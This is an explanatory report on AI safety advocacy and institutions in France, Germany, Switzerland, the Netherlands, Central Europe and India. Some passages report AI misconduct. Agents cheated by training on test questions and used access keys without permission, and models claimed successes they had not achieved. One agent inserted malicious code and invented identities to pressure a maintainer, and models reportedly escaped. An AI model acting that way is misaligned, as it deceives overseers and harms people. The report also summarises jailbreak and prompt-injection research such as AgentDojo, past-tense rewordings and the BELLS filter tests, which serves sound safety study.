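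The Paris summit also had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had limited attendance to 100 people from 30 countries. Macron announced commitments to invest more than €109 billion in French AI over the following years. Most of this was private money for data centers, and the largest sums came from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investor Brookfield. In his speech, Macron promoted France's nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug baby, plug!" He described a European approach to AI that would protect intellectual property, creativity and children, but did not include safety among its main features.

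People discussed the loss of human control over AI mostly at the summit's roughly 100 side events, held over about ten days. Yoshua Bengio, who had coordinated the first International AI Safety Report, spoke at many of them. The report came out a week before the summit, but leaders said little about the risks it described. Many AI companies had written the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. According to CSIS, none of them presented its framework in Paris, and they used the stage to show new products instead.

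The final declaration dealt with making AI "inclusive and sustainable". Its signatories agreed to launch a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, work on AI's environmental impact and set up observatories to study its effect on jobs. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed it, compared with 29 at the British summit and 11 in Seoul.

The United States and Britain refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance warned Europe against hasty regulation in his speech, and his call for optimism was close to Macron's message.

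Safety organizations were dismayed because AI models had become far more capable since the British summit and governments had responded by talking about going faster. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, urged countries not to sign the declaration. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

The organizers defended the summit by arguing that AI affects every country, that most countries have more immediate concerns than frontier models, and that a meeting of 30 countries with advanced AI industries could not represent the rest. France had not dropped safety. "Trust in AI" was one of the summit's five official themes, and the government had opened its own evaluation institute ten days before the summit.

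This defense explains the wider agenda better than it explains the weak result. The organizers of a broad summit could still have asked companies to report on the promises they had made in Seoul nine months before. The wider agenda also made consensus much harder to reach, according to CSIS. Some European officials were so disappointed by the lack of tangible results that they considered asking for an end to the summits.

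Local safety groups had been as close to the organizers as they could reasonably expect. CeSIA says the summit's consultation report cited CeSIA's contribution 11 times. CeSIA also co-organized a symposium with Bengio and Stuart Russell and, according to its director, Ségerie, hosted an official side event with the United Nations and the research organizations GovAI and METR. None of this put loss of control on the leaders' agenda. A group in a future host country should ask early who will write the declaration, and treat invitations to speak at side events as a much smaller success than influencing that text.

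### CeSIA, SaferAI and Pause IA

France's safety organizations have chosen different ways to deal with a government that backs a national AI company. Two of them, CeSIA and SaferAI, have roots in EffiSciences, which created ML4Good. Ségerie ran EffiSciences' AI safety unit from 2022 to 2024 and then became CeSIA's director. Siméon Campos, who co-founded EffiSciences, leads SaferAI and has advised CeSIA.

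CeSIA began in March 2024 and within a year had eight employees and three freelancers working on university teaching, policy, technical research and public outreach. It admitted at the time that this was a lot to take on and that it might narrow its focus. By 2026, Ségerie was leading a team of seven, and the separate organization created for ML4Good had taken over the bootcamps. CeSIA now divides its policy work into French, European and international tracks.

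CeSIA started with teaching. It offers accredited courses on the safety of general-purpose AI at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, two of the country's most selective institutions. Many of France's future AI researchers and senior officials attend such schools, so a course there can reach people who would never apply to a safety fellowship. Teaching there also gives the lecturers credibility in France that a think tank with foreign donors would otherwise struggle to get.

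CeSIA has sought out possible opponents in its policy work. It invited Mistral to a series of round tables, along with the OECD, Mozilla and the French authorities for data protection and cybersecurity. It also tries to show officials concrete failures and avoids abstract arguments about future superintelligence. Some of these failures come from BELLS, its test of filters meant to detect dangerous requests to AI models. CeSIA found that every filter it tested caught fewer than 35% of the jailbreaks in at least one set of examples.

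Most of the evidence for CeSIA's influence is its own account, though outsiders can check some of it:

| CeSIA's claim | How to check it | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| It teaches accredited courses at two leading institutions | University catalogues and recorded lectures | Access to strong students |
| The summit's consultation report cited it 11 times | The report | That the organizers read its contribution |
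| The Code of Practice includes its recommendations word for word | Compare its submissions with the final text | Influence on the wording, unless others proposed the same words |
| A YouTube video made with its help had 4 million views | The video's page | A large audience, but not changed minds |

CeSIA once estimated that a video with three million views had reached almost 10% of French YouTube users. That assumes every view came from a different person in France. Figures for unique viewers, which the video's owner can see, would make the estimate more convincing.

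SaferAI chose a more technical role. It rates AI companies on how well they identify, assess and reduce risks, and on who inside the company is responsible for doing so. In July 2025, Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, and xAI lowest, at 18%. The ratings rely on what companies publish, so a company could raise its score by publishing a better document without changing its behavior. Still, comparing every company against the same list of practices is useful in France because it lets critics discuss Mistral without appearing to single it out.

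SaferAI's work on European standards is less visible and may matter more. Many standards committee members come from large companies, so a few specialists from a nonprofit can change a text that Mistral and its American rivals will later have to follow.

Pause IA, the French branch of PauseAI, relies on public protest. PauseAI groups demonstrated in several countries around the time of the Paris summit. A protest movement can say things that would end an adviser's access to a ministry, and it can make the advisers' demands look moderate. It can also make all safety groups look hostile to French industry, because officials may not tell the groups apart. There is little evidence on which effect has been stronger in France.

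The people behind these organizations form a small circle. CeSIA and SaferAI both have roots in EffiSciences, and Campos has advised CeSIA, so an official who hears the same advice from both may mistake it for two independent opinions. CeSIA's funding is also a problem in a debate about sovereignty, because none of the main early funders it names is French. Apart from a few with no obvious nationality, they are in Germany, Britain, Sweden and the United States. A modest grant from a French foundation might therefore be worth more to CeSIA than the amount suggests.

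### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

CeSIA's best-known project, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, bypassed the French government. CeSIA organized it with The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The call asks governments to agree on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for. Possible prohibitions include AI control of nuclear weapons and AI systems copying themselves without permission. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, presented the call at the UN General Assembly in September 2025.

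More than 200 people signed, including 12 Nobel laureates. CeSIA counts 11 former heads of state among them in its 2026 recruitment notice and 10 in its director's résumé. Ségerie also reports over 300 media mentions and a reference by Bengio at the UN Security Council. These are impressive results for an organization of CeSIA's size. Ressa's speech and the signatures are public.

The demand was for an international agreement, with ways to enforce it, by the end of 2026. In early December, governments had issued declarations but made no such agreement. CeSIA kept trying to turn the idea into something officials could negotiate. In February 2026, it held a workshop in Delhi with officials from the EU, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark, Canada and UNESCO, but Ségerie names no French official among them.

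The international route has an advantage in a country with a national champion because Mistral loses nothing to its competitors if every country accepts the same limit. This weakens the government's usual objection. CeSIA made this argument in a recruitment notice in spring 2026, saying that no company should have to choose between caution and survival. It compared AI companies to the banks that set their own capital requirements before the 2008 crisis, and gave itself 18 months, until about the end of 2027, to help replace voluntary commitments with binding ones. However, the United States can block this route, and a French group has almost no influence there.

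### INESIA, an institute without its own legal entity

INESIA, the evaluation institute that France opened before the summit, consists of four public bodies, according to LNE (2025): the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer-science institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, which provides regulators with technical expertise. The government did not create a new legal entity.

Building INESIA from four existing organizations made it quick and cheap to set up. One of them, LNE, had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems in over 15 years. But the researchers still belong to those organizations, which have other work to do. INESIA can't hire anyone or sign a contract itself, so a group that wants to work with it has to approach one of the members. CeSIA built links with LNE before INESIA existed and advised the government on setting it up.

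The arrangement also makes the institute's size hard to measure. LNE and ANSSI describe its members and tasks without giving a headcount or a budget. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) reports the closest published figure, €13.5 million for an Inria research program on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI. Inria runs the program under France 2030, the state's investment plan, and the money isn't INESIA's budget. The €13.5 million amounts to about €1 for every €8,000 of investment announced at the summit. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, since the program and the investments never competed for the same money.

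INESIA presented its work at a public event on 7 December 2026, 22 months after its launch. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists four subjects: cyberattacks, AI agents, sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry, and information manipulation. The most substantial result was a technical report on cybersecurity by ANSSI, Inria and PEReN. They tested AI models on flaws in the Linux operating system and on a replica of a road tunnel, where models took control of the ventilation. *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux* (Boero, 2026) reports that the models also claimed successes they had not achieved.

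These are national-security subjects. Loss of control is not on the list, although work on agents may touch on it. The choice reflects who runs INESIA. The government's defense and security secretariat steers it together with the economy ministry's business department, which also promotes French industry. That department would be in an awkward position if INESIA found a serious problem in a Mistral model. A clear rule on publishing results about French companies would help, and the demand is modest enough for a safety group to win.

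ANSSI's plans for 2027 also offer more immediate openings. The agency lists plans to improve evaluation methods, develop French expertise in attacking models, follow up incidents and work more closely with other French evaluators. A group that can supply a good test or a trained red-teamer will find it easier to argue from these plans than to make a general appeal to take AI risk seriously. The group can also appeal to national pride. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presents the institute's work as a way for France to have influence in AI safety while it is far behind the United States and China in building models.

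### The OpinionWay poll and French policy

In spring 2026, CeSIA published a poll it had commissioned from the French firm OpinionWay. Only 8% of respondents wanted to speed up the development of AI in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it down sharply or pause it temporarily. Asked about priorities, 62% thought AI should be "oriented above all toward safety, rights and ethics", and 21% chose "performance and innovation". CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* reports that 75% feared losing control of some AI systems, and nearly eight in ten supported international agreements to ban the most dangerous uses and capabilities.

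CeSIA's article doesn't include the sample size or the full questions. If OpinionWay interviewed about 1,000 people, as is common, the margin of error would be about two percentage points for the 8% and three for the 42%. Half of the respondents chose neither acceleration nor a sharp slowdown, so the poll doesn't show a majority for a pause. The wording is a bigger concern than the margin of error, because the poll set safety, rights and ethics, which are all attractive, against performance, and many people presumably want both. CeSIA could answer these doubts by publishing the full questionnaire and tables.

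The poll also doesn't show how much people care. Someone can fear losing control of AI and still vote based on pensions or immigration. CeSIA calls the gap between public opinion and policy "underexploited", which is fair, but politicians will probably want evidence that ignoring it would lose them votes.

French policy changed in the months after the poll. According to Loupia's *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace* (2026), Macron devoted an entire defense council to AI on 14 October 2026, which put it on a level with nuclear weapons and space. In November, he brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and online. He came out of the talks with three priorities: independent public assessment of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers (Open Magazine, *Macron Sets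 Out Three AI Safety Priorities*). Stanciuc reported that Mistral signed the resulting declaration. The French group CeSIA found it too weak.

Public opinion probably had little to do with the change. When CeSIA published its results, France had already made a consensus on AI safety one of its priorities for the G7, the group of large industrial democracies it chaired in 2026. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to that G7 work, a UN Security Council meeting and the Finnish-Norwegian call, but not to public demand. The year's incidents and the cyber abilities of the newest models are a simpler explanation. They made safety a matter of national security, which a French president can take up while still backing Mistral.

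The government is also still trying to compete in AI. On 2 December, it announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for "sovereign" European AI research (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). The next day, Macron called for more public and private investment to keep up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment*, 2026). Legislation has also lagged behind speeches. When the defense council met, the National Assembly had still not held a full-session debate on a cybersecurity law that was almost two years past the EU's deadline.

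French safety groups will therefore get further with demands that a supporter of Mistral can accept, such as state capacity to test every frontier model, including American ones. They should also take these demands to people besides Macron, who has to leave office in spring 2027. The candidates to succeed him broadly agree that France must prepare for the upheaval AI will cause, but Euronews' *What AI policy for France's next president?* (2026) found them divided over how to achieve technological sovereignty and what role Europe should play. CeSIA reports that large majorities across the political spectrum supported its proposals, including compulsory independent audits and incident reporting, so the poll may be more useful in the campaign than it was with the current government.

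## Turning research into public institutions in Germany, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Central Europe

Germany publishes more than twice as many articles on AI safety as France, but it opened a national institute 19 months after France opened INESIA. German advocates had published detailed designs long before the government acted, so their proposals can be compared with the institute it created.

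### The proposals for a German institute

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Germany promised to support the creation of AI safety institutes. By the following spring, Germany and Italy were the only signatories outside the international network of these institutes. Fox and Leicht (2025), in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, called on the next government to catch up. Both worked at KIRA, a small Berlin think tank.

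They argued that Germany couldn't leave the work to others. The United States and Britain might not share what their institutes found, especially if it affected their national interests, and Germany would need specialists to judge whatever they did share. The EU's AI Office has no mandate for national security, and companies might be more open with an adviser than with a regulator.

The proposed institute would spot new trends in AI, advise the government on AI and national security, and research AI-enabled threats. It would have no power to regulate and would work separately from the Federal Network Agency, which was due to enforce the AI Act in Germany. Fox and Leicht suggested setting it up as a company owned by the federal government, with a budget of about €60 million a year, similar to that of its British counterpart.

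KIRA sent the article to the Chancellery and three ministries on the day it came out, according to its entry in Germany's public register of lobbyists, *Kira* (Lobbyregister, 2026). In 2025, it had the equivalent of 2.25 full-time staff working on lobbying and spent €110,000 to €120,000 on this work. About two-thirds of its donations came from the GTR Foundation, the charity behind the German fund of the same name. KIRA is therefore harder to criticise as foreign-funded than CeSIA, but it depends heavily on one donor.

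Academics from DFKI (the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence), the CISPA cybersecurity center in Saarbrücken, and the universities of Oxford and Freiburg produced a broader design. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* explains that one of them, Kevin Baum, wanted a "roof" to connect existing authorities, researchers and companies instead of another separate center. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that DFKI researchers also wanted the institute to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment, health care and law enforcement.

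The broader design would give more ministries and professors a reason to support the institute. But the institute could then spend years on hiring software without ever testing a frontier model, a risk that KIRA's design avoids.

### Claude Mythos and the decision of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company didn't release it to the public. The British AI Security Institute got early access, and CERTAIN reports that it was the only government body outside the United States to do so. One of the institute's tests involved taking over a simulated company network in 32 steps. Mythos was the first model to complete them all, in 3 of 10 attempts.

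Germany had to rely on what Britain published. A public debate followed about whether attackers could use Mythos against the German financial system. On 7 May, the association of German AI companies wrote to the Chancellery, several ministries and members of parliament (Lobbyregister, 2026). In *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität*, Rothe, Abbou and colleagues (2026) cited the British test and complained that Europe had no reliable picture of what such models could do. They asked for a national task force rather than an institute.

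Bitkom, a digital industry association with more than 2,300 members, did want an institute. Its *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) also cites Mythos, and asks for at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that. It asks the government to release the money only as the institute recruits leading experts.

The National Security Council, chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, decided on 8 June to found the institute. Until then, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had done this kind of work, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

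### A "virtual" institute

The new institute is "virtual" because it draws on two existing agencies while the government decides on a permanent structure. The BSI examines security, such as whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The Federal Network Agency, best known for regulating telecommunications and energy, covers safety more broadly. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) reports that loss of control is getting more attention.

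*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this core was already working in early August. The institute officially started in Berlin on 31 August, without a photo call or ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). The government has promised a larger institute in a second phase, possibly in another city. Saarland wants it in Saarbrücken and has offered to cover its rent for a time.

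**Pay and legal form.** Bodies that depend on federal money normally can't pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. SPRIND, a state-owned company that funds high-risk inventions, is an exception. A special law lets it approve higher salaries itself when it has compelling reasons, and carry over 30% of its annual federal funding into later years, which would be €18 million under KIRA's proposed budget. Pralle and colleagues favor a similar company for the institute, but point out that SPRIND's freedom comes from the special law, not its status as a company. Advocates would therefore gain little from securing a company without such a law.

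The German government told parliament in October that it had no concrete plans for the AI safety institute's long-term organization, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

**Independence.** Both agencies behind the institute are regulators, though the institute is not. Developers might worry that the Federal Network Agency would use what they tell the institute in confidence to ask the European Commission to act. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies. Wählisch worries instead that nobody has decided who must act when the institute finds a serious danger. A rule that protects companies' secrets completely would make that problem worse. The government could address both concerns by publishing in advance how serious a danger must be before the institute reports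 a named company.

**Access to models.** Bitkom expects companies to give the institute unreleased models voluntarily once its research is good enough, as they did in Britain. But in September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites an American official who described this as the policy for every new frontier model. If the British institute has to wait, a German one with less to offer should expect to wait at least as long.

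German evaluators could also seek access by offering to work for the AI Office, which has had the legal power to demand it since August. However, this would involve the institute in enforcement, giving companies less reason to trust it as a purely scientific partner.

The institute will also need to test models safely. In July 2026, the British institute gave an AI agent open internet access and did not actively monitor it. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The BSI's security experience should help Germany avoid a similar incident, and independent researchers could offer to review the test environment.

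### What the advocates caused

The table compares the main demands with the situation in late October 2026.

| Demand | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A national institute | KIRA, DFKI and CISPA researchers, Bitkom | Open since 31 August |
| No regulatory powers | KIRA, Bitkom | Adopted |
| Clear separation from the Federal Network Agency | KIRA | The agency is half of the institute's core |
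| A state-owned company | KIRA, Bitkom | Undecided |
| Exemption from federal pay limits | KIRA, Bitkom | Undecided |
| €60–75 million a year | KIRA, Bitkom | No long-term funding plan |

The advocates probably didn't cause the decision itself. Nothing visible happened for about a year after KIRA's article, and then the government acted within about two months of the Mythos announcement. The Council's decision also seems to have dealt mainly with cybersecurity, the subject of the Mythos debate.

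They may have influenced the design, but the evidence is weak. The British institute has no regulatory powers either, so officials who copied it would have made the same choice. The demands that went beyond the British example, such as the state-owned company, are still undecided. Loss of control was on Bitkom's list in June and was one of the institute's subjects by the time it opened, but the escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that summer could equally explain why it was included.

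KIRA, a think tank with three lobbyists, may have contributed most by persuading Bitkom, an association that ministers can't easily ignore. By the end of June 2026, both were asking for a state-owned company, an exemption from pay limits and eventual access to classified information. KIRA had proposed the company 15 months earlier, in an article that didn't mention the other two points. But Bitkom could have reached the same design on its own by studying Britain and SPRIND. The Lobbyregister entry *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026) shows that OpenAI didn't register as lobbying for a German institute until August, so it is unlikely to have influenced the June decision.

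Even a small chance of success could justify this kind of campaign. Starting an institute with a €60 million annual budget one day earlier would bring forward about €164,000 of public spending, more than KIRA spent on lobbying in all of 2025. It is harder for a small think tank to survive a year without results and still have staff and a finished design when ministers suddenly want one.

### Germany's research base

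The institute will have to recruit from a small pool of specialists. One source is the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, which opened in 2023 with a pledge of €100 million from the Hector Foundation, a German charity. It lets researchers lead a group early in their careers, and several of its groups work on safety.

One of its results concerns using AI models to check other models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Geiping and colleagues measured how often two models make the same mistakes, after adjusting for each model's accuracy. If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1%. If they make identical mistakes, both will be wrong on 10%, and the checker will miss every error. The researchers found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges favor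 models similar to themselves. An institute that relies on AI judges should therefore choose ones that differ from the model under test.

Another Tübingen project, PostTrainBench (2026), gave AI agents ten hours on one powerful chip to train a small language model. The best agent's models averaged 23%, compared with 51% for the versions the original developers had trained. Newer agents would probably do much better, so the more lasting finding is that some agents cheated by training on the test questions, and some found access keys and used them without permission.

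German researchers also help write the International AI Safety Report, which summarizes the evidence on advanced AI for governments without recommending policies. Daniel Privitera, KIRA's founder, co-led the writing of the first full edition in 2025. Philip Fox of KIRA and Maksym Andriushchenko of ELLIS Tübingen contributed to the 2026 edition. Antonio Krüger, who heads DFKI, is Germany's representative, according to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published*. This work is a good way for a think tank as small as KIRA to gain officials' trust, because they can read the report even if they have never heard of the organization.

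### Switzerland

Swiss research has influenced government testing more directly than Swiss policy work has. In Saarbrücken in 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues showed that an attacker can take control of an AI assistant by hiding instructions in a web page or email that it reads. A team led by researchers at ETH Zurich then built AgentDojo (2024), a test with 97 ordinary tasks, such as managing email or making bank transfers, and 629 cases in which hidden instructions are meant to divert the agent.

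The American AI safety institute used AgentDojo in January 2025 to test a model from Anthropic, and new attacks raised the attack success rate from 11% to 81%. A university group had supplied a government with a working test in less than a year, without lobbying. The researchers had published their code as well as a paper, so the institute didn't have to build the test itself.

Researchers in Lausanne are also good at finding weaknesses in AI models. In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion at EPFL found that models often refused a harmful request but answered when asked how people *used to* do the same thing. With 20 such rewordings per request, the success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88%. Andriushchenko later moved to Tübingen, which shows that a researcher can build a career in safety without going to London or California. OpenAI and Anthropic also recruit in Zurich, so Swiss universities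 can lose researchers to AI companies without anyone leaving the country.

Pour Demain, a think tank with offices in Bern and Brussels, works on policy. Its Brussels office matters to Switzerland because Swiss companies have to follow the AI Act when they sell in the EU, although Switzerland had no vote on the law. In February 2025, the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to change the law sector by sector instead of copying the AI Act. It planned to present a draft for consultation by the end of 2026. Any Swiss organization can respond, so the consultation is an obvious opportunity for a group with specific proposals.

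Most countries have diplomats in Geneva, so people working there can reach many governments at once. The Simon Institute advises these diplomats on how the UN deals with advanced AI. This work is a better fit for people who know how diplomats negotiate than for machine-learning researchers, and it can take years to produce results.

The AI summit due in Geneva in 2027 gives all these groups a deadline. To do better than the French groups did in Paris, they should offer the officials drafting the declaration two or three sentences that other governments could accept. A promise by companies to report publicly on the commitments they made in Seoul would be a good candidate, since the companies would only have to account for what they have already agreed to do.

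### The Netherlands

Dutch organizations have aimed more at the public. Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in spring 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4. A few people held its first protest that May, outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. PauseAI calls for an international treaty that would stop developers from training the most powerful general-purpose systems until they can make them safe and the systems are under democratic control. Volunteers started groups in other countries, and PauseAI coordinated protests in about a dozen of them shortly before the Seoul summit in 2024.

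PauseAI had one of its clearest successes in London, where it protested outside Google DeepMind's office in 2025 because the company had been late in publishing safety information about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Sixty British parliamentarians then signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking a promise it had made in Seoul. Politicians could support this complaint much more easily than a worldwide pause, because they could compare a written promise with what the company had done.

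The Netherlands also has a protest target that the Bay Area and London lack. ASML, near Eindhoven, is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has blocked exports of these machines to China since 2019, under American pressure. Protesters can therefore argue that the state already treats the machines as a security matter.

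A demand that ASML stop selling its chipmaking machines has little chance of success, because ASML is one of the most valuable companies in the Netherlands. Even if sales stopped, the machines already in use would go on making chips for years, including chips for phones and cars. Dutch support for an international system to track advanced AI chips is a more realistic goal and would fit the government's existing export controls.

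The Existential Risk Observatory, founded by Otto Barten in Amsterdam in 2021, works through newspapers and public debates. In a 2023 study for the organization, Alexia Georgiadis asked American and Dutch participants to list possible causes of human extinction before and after they saw an article or video about AI. More of them listed AI afterwards. This is evidence that a short article or video can raise awareness, but people who remember a subject they have just read about won't necessarily vote on it.

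The organization has since turned to treaty design. In 2025, Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a treaty that would require strict oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A network of AI safety institutes would check the models and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. These institutes would need the regulatory powers that KIRA and Bitkom did not want the German institute to have. The two designs could be compatible if governments built expertise first and added powers later, but companies might then have good reason to worry about what they share today.

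### Prague, Budapest and Warsaw

Prague has the strongest research in Central Europe. Jan Kulveit, who previously worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University. The group studies what happens when many AI systems and people interact, while most technical safety research looks at one model at a time.

The group is best known for *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, which argues that people could lose control of the future even if no AI system seizes power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI replaces people in these roles, that dependence weakens. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less need to satisfy voters, and a company that keeps people in charge may lose to competitors that don't.

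One reply is that people could notice this with the help of loyal AI systems and vote to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because competition pushes companies and states in the same direction even when nobody wants the result. How quickly people would lose influence is hard to test, but the group has tested a smaller part of the problem. In a 2025 experiment, language models chose between products, research papers and films based on descriptions. They preferred descriptions written by a language model more often than human judges did. If companies let AI systems choose suppliers or job applicants, people who write their own texts could be at a disadvantage.

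This research has given Prague an international reputation, but the Czech Republic has no national AI safety institute. A research group can easily have more readers in California than in its own country's ministries. For Czech officials to use the findings, someone has to turn them into advice, and academics get little credit for doing that.

Communities in Hungary and Poland are at an earlier stage. AI Safety Hungary mainly runs courses, while Polish volunteers organize talks and meetings. Poland may offer the better opportunity for policy work, because its government has proposed a Commission for the Development and Security of AI to enforce the AI Act. Polish uses the same word for safety and security, which gives local researchers a natural argument for including loss of control in the commission's work.

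### Advice, protest and research compared

| Route | What it needs | What it has achieved | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert advice | Two or three people whom officials trust, a specific design and money for at least a year | A design ready when Germany decided to act, with unclear influence on the result | An event outside the advisers' control may decide the timing |
| Protest | Volunteers, a visible target and a demand that politicians can repeat | National groups in many countries and support from 60 British parliamentarians | No treaty, pause or change in ASML's exports |
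| Academic research | Senior researchers, computing power and several years of funding | A test that the American institute used, and authors for the international report | Findings may never reach officials at home |

A new group should choose an approach that suits the people it already has. Ten volunteers without a senior researcher could organize a protest within a month, but they couldn't build AgentDojo. Two former civil servants would probably waste their contacts by starting with a protest.

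In Warsaw, expert advice is the most promising route because of the proposed commission. Two people could write a short plan for the commission's work on frontier models, then ask a professor to check the technical part and a business association to support the plan. They should do this while the commission is still being designed. In Germany, the BSI and the Federal Network Agency already run the institute, so advocates now have to persuade the government to change an arrangement it has only just made.

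## Using an international summit to build a field in India

Organizers can plan for a summit, unlike a crisis such as the one over Claude Mythos, which comes without warning. India hosted the fourth international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, a year after the one in Paris. The year in between gave a small, scattered safety community time to prepare for a week when ministers, funders and journalists would all be in one city.

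### Many engineers and few safety jobs

The Indian government says India has the world's second-largest pool of highly skilled AI and data specialists and ranks first in AI skills. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), by parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, repeats both claims. The skills ranking comes from Stanford's AI Index and is based on the skills people list on LinkedIn, so it is weak evidence of how many people could run a research project. The same committee named a shortage of skills as one of three main barriers to using AI on a large scale, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*.

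*What 300 conversations taught us about community building*, by the organizers of two effective altruism conferences in India, describes plenty of technical talent but few organizations to hire it, and people who miss opportunities because nobody has trained them in research. Many also expect to support parents or younger siblings, so they drop out when months pass without progress or a decent salary. The organizers found strong demand for mentors and long-term roles rather than one-off events, which is a concern for any plan built around a summit.

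India's government prioritizes access to AI and its use in public services. Its main program, the IndiaAI Mission, has about ₹104 billion for five years. Computing gets 44% of this, while Safe and Trusted AI, which funds safety projects, gets 0.2%, or a little over $2 million. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) include "Innovation over Restraint" among their seven principles. According to Reddy in *#155 A sneak peak into the Indian Government's thinking on AI*, officials are proud of uses such as a chatbot that tells farmers about government schemes in 11 regional languages.

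Indian researchers have also long worked on fairness and public services. In December 2024, the government told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2024), that its first safety projects covered topics such as bias, privacy, algorithm auditing and machine unlearning (making a model forget some of its training data). Someone who has audited a welfare system for caste bias already knows how to test software and argue with the ministry that bought it. An organizer could recruit such people by asking them to test AI agents.

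### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

Two Delhi think tanks published ideas for an Indian safety institute in autumn 2024. Chaudhuri (2024) wrote *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* for Carnegie India, and Sahiba (2024) wrote *India's AI Safety Institute* while working at The Dialogue. The government also consulted companies, academics and civil society that year. At the end of January 2025, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute.

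IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub inside the IndiaAI Mission that universities and companies join to take on projects. In a later call for partners, IndiaAI said each partner would host a "cell" for technical work assigned by the institute. The Indian Institutes of Technology, other universities and public research bodies could apply. A new safety group will probably find it easiest to work with the institute through a professor at one of these.

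Officials have given conflicting impressions of whether the institute exists. A 2025 government statement in *India to host AI impact summit 2026* (The Morung Express) said India had already established it. In March 2026, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described its network as connecting universities, startups and ministries. But in October, Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said the mission would add projects after the institute was formally constituted (*India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, Business Standard, 2026). The institute therefore seems not to have formally existed 20 months after its announcement. A week before Shrivastava's comments, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that other countries would define safety for the developing world if India waited.

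The funded projects are the best measure of what the institute does. The first round produced eight. In the second, the government chose five from more than 400 proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). In October 2026, Shrivastava gave the total as 13, the sum of those two rounds, so the mission appears to have added no projects in the year that included the summit. If the whole five-year safety budget went to these 13, each would get about $170,000. That could support a small university team for a few years, but not an institute like London's.

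There is little sign that the institute has full-time evaluators or has published tests of its own. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained in October that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". This is true only if safety is defined narrowly, since Indian researchers do test models for bias. But his complaint suggests an obvious first project, which is to fix the AI judges that the international network of safety institutes found unreliable in Hindi and Telugu. An Indian university is better placed to do that than most of the network's members.

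### Which independent groups are active

The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras is the academic group with the closest links to the government. Its head, Balaraman Ravindran, chaired the committee that drafted the 2025 guidelines, and the centre's *AISI (AI Safety Institute)* page lists the institute among its advisory work in 2026.

Carnegie India also recruited recent graduates this year for a one-year technology policy program in New Delhi, with a 1 April deadline, according to the listing *Young Ambassador, Technology and Society Program, Carnegie India*. The program covers subjects such as semiconductors and space as well as AI, so a graduate who wants to work on severe risks would have to seek out that work. Sahiba's article for The Dialogue is two years old, so a newcomer should ask what that think tank has done on safety since.

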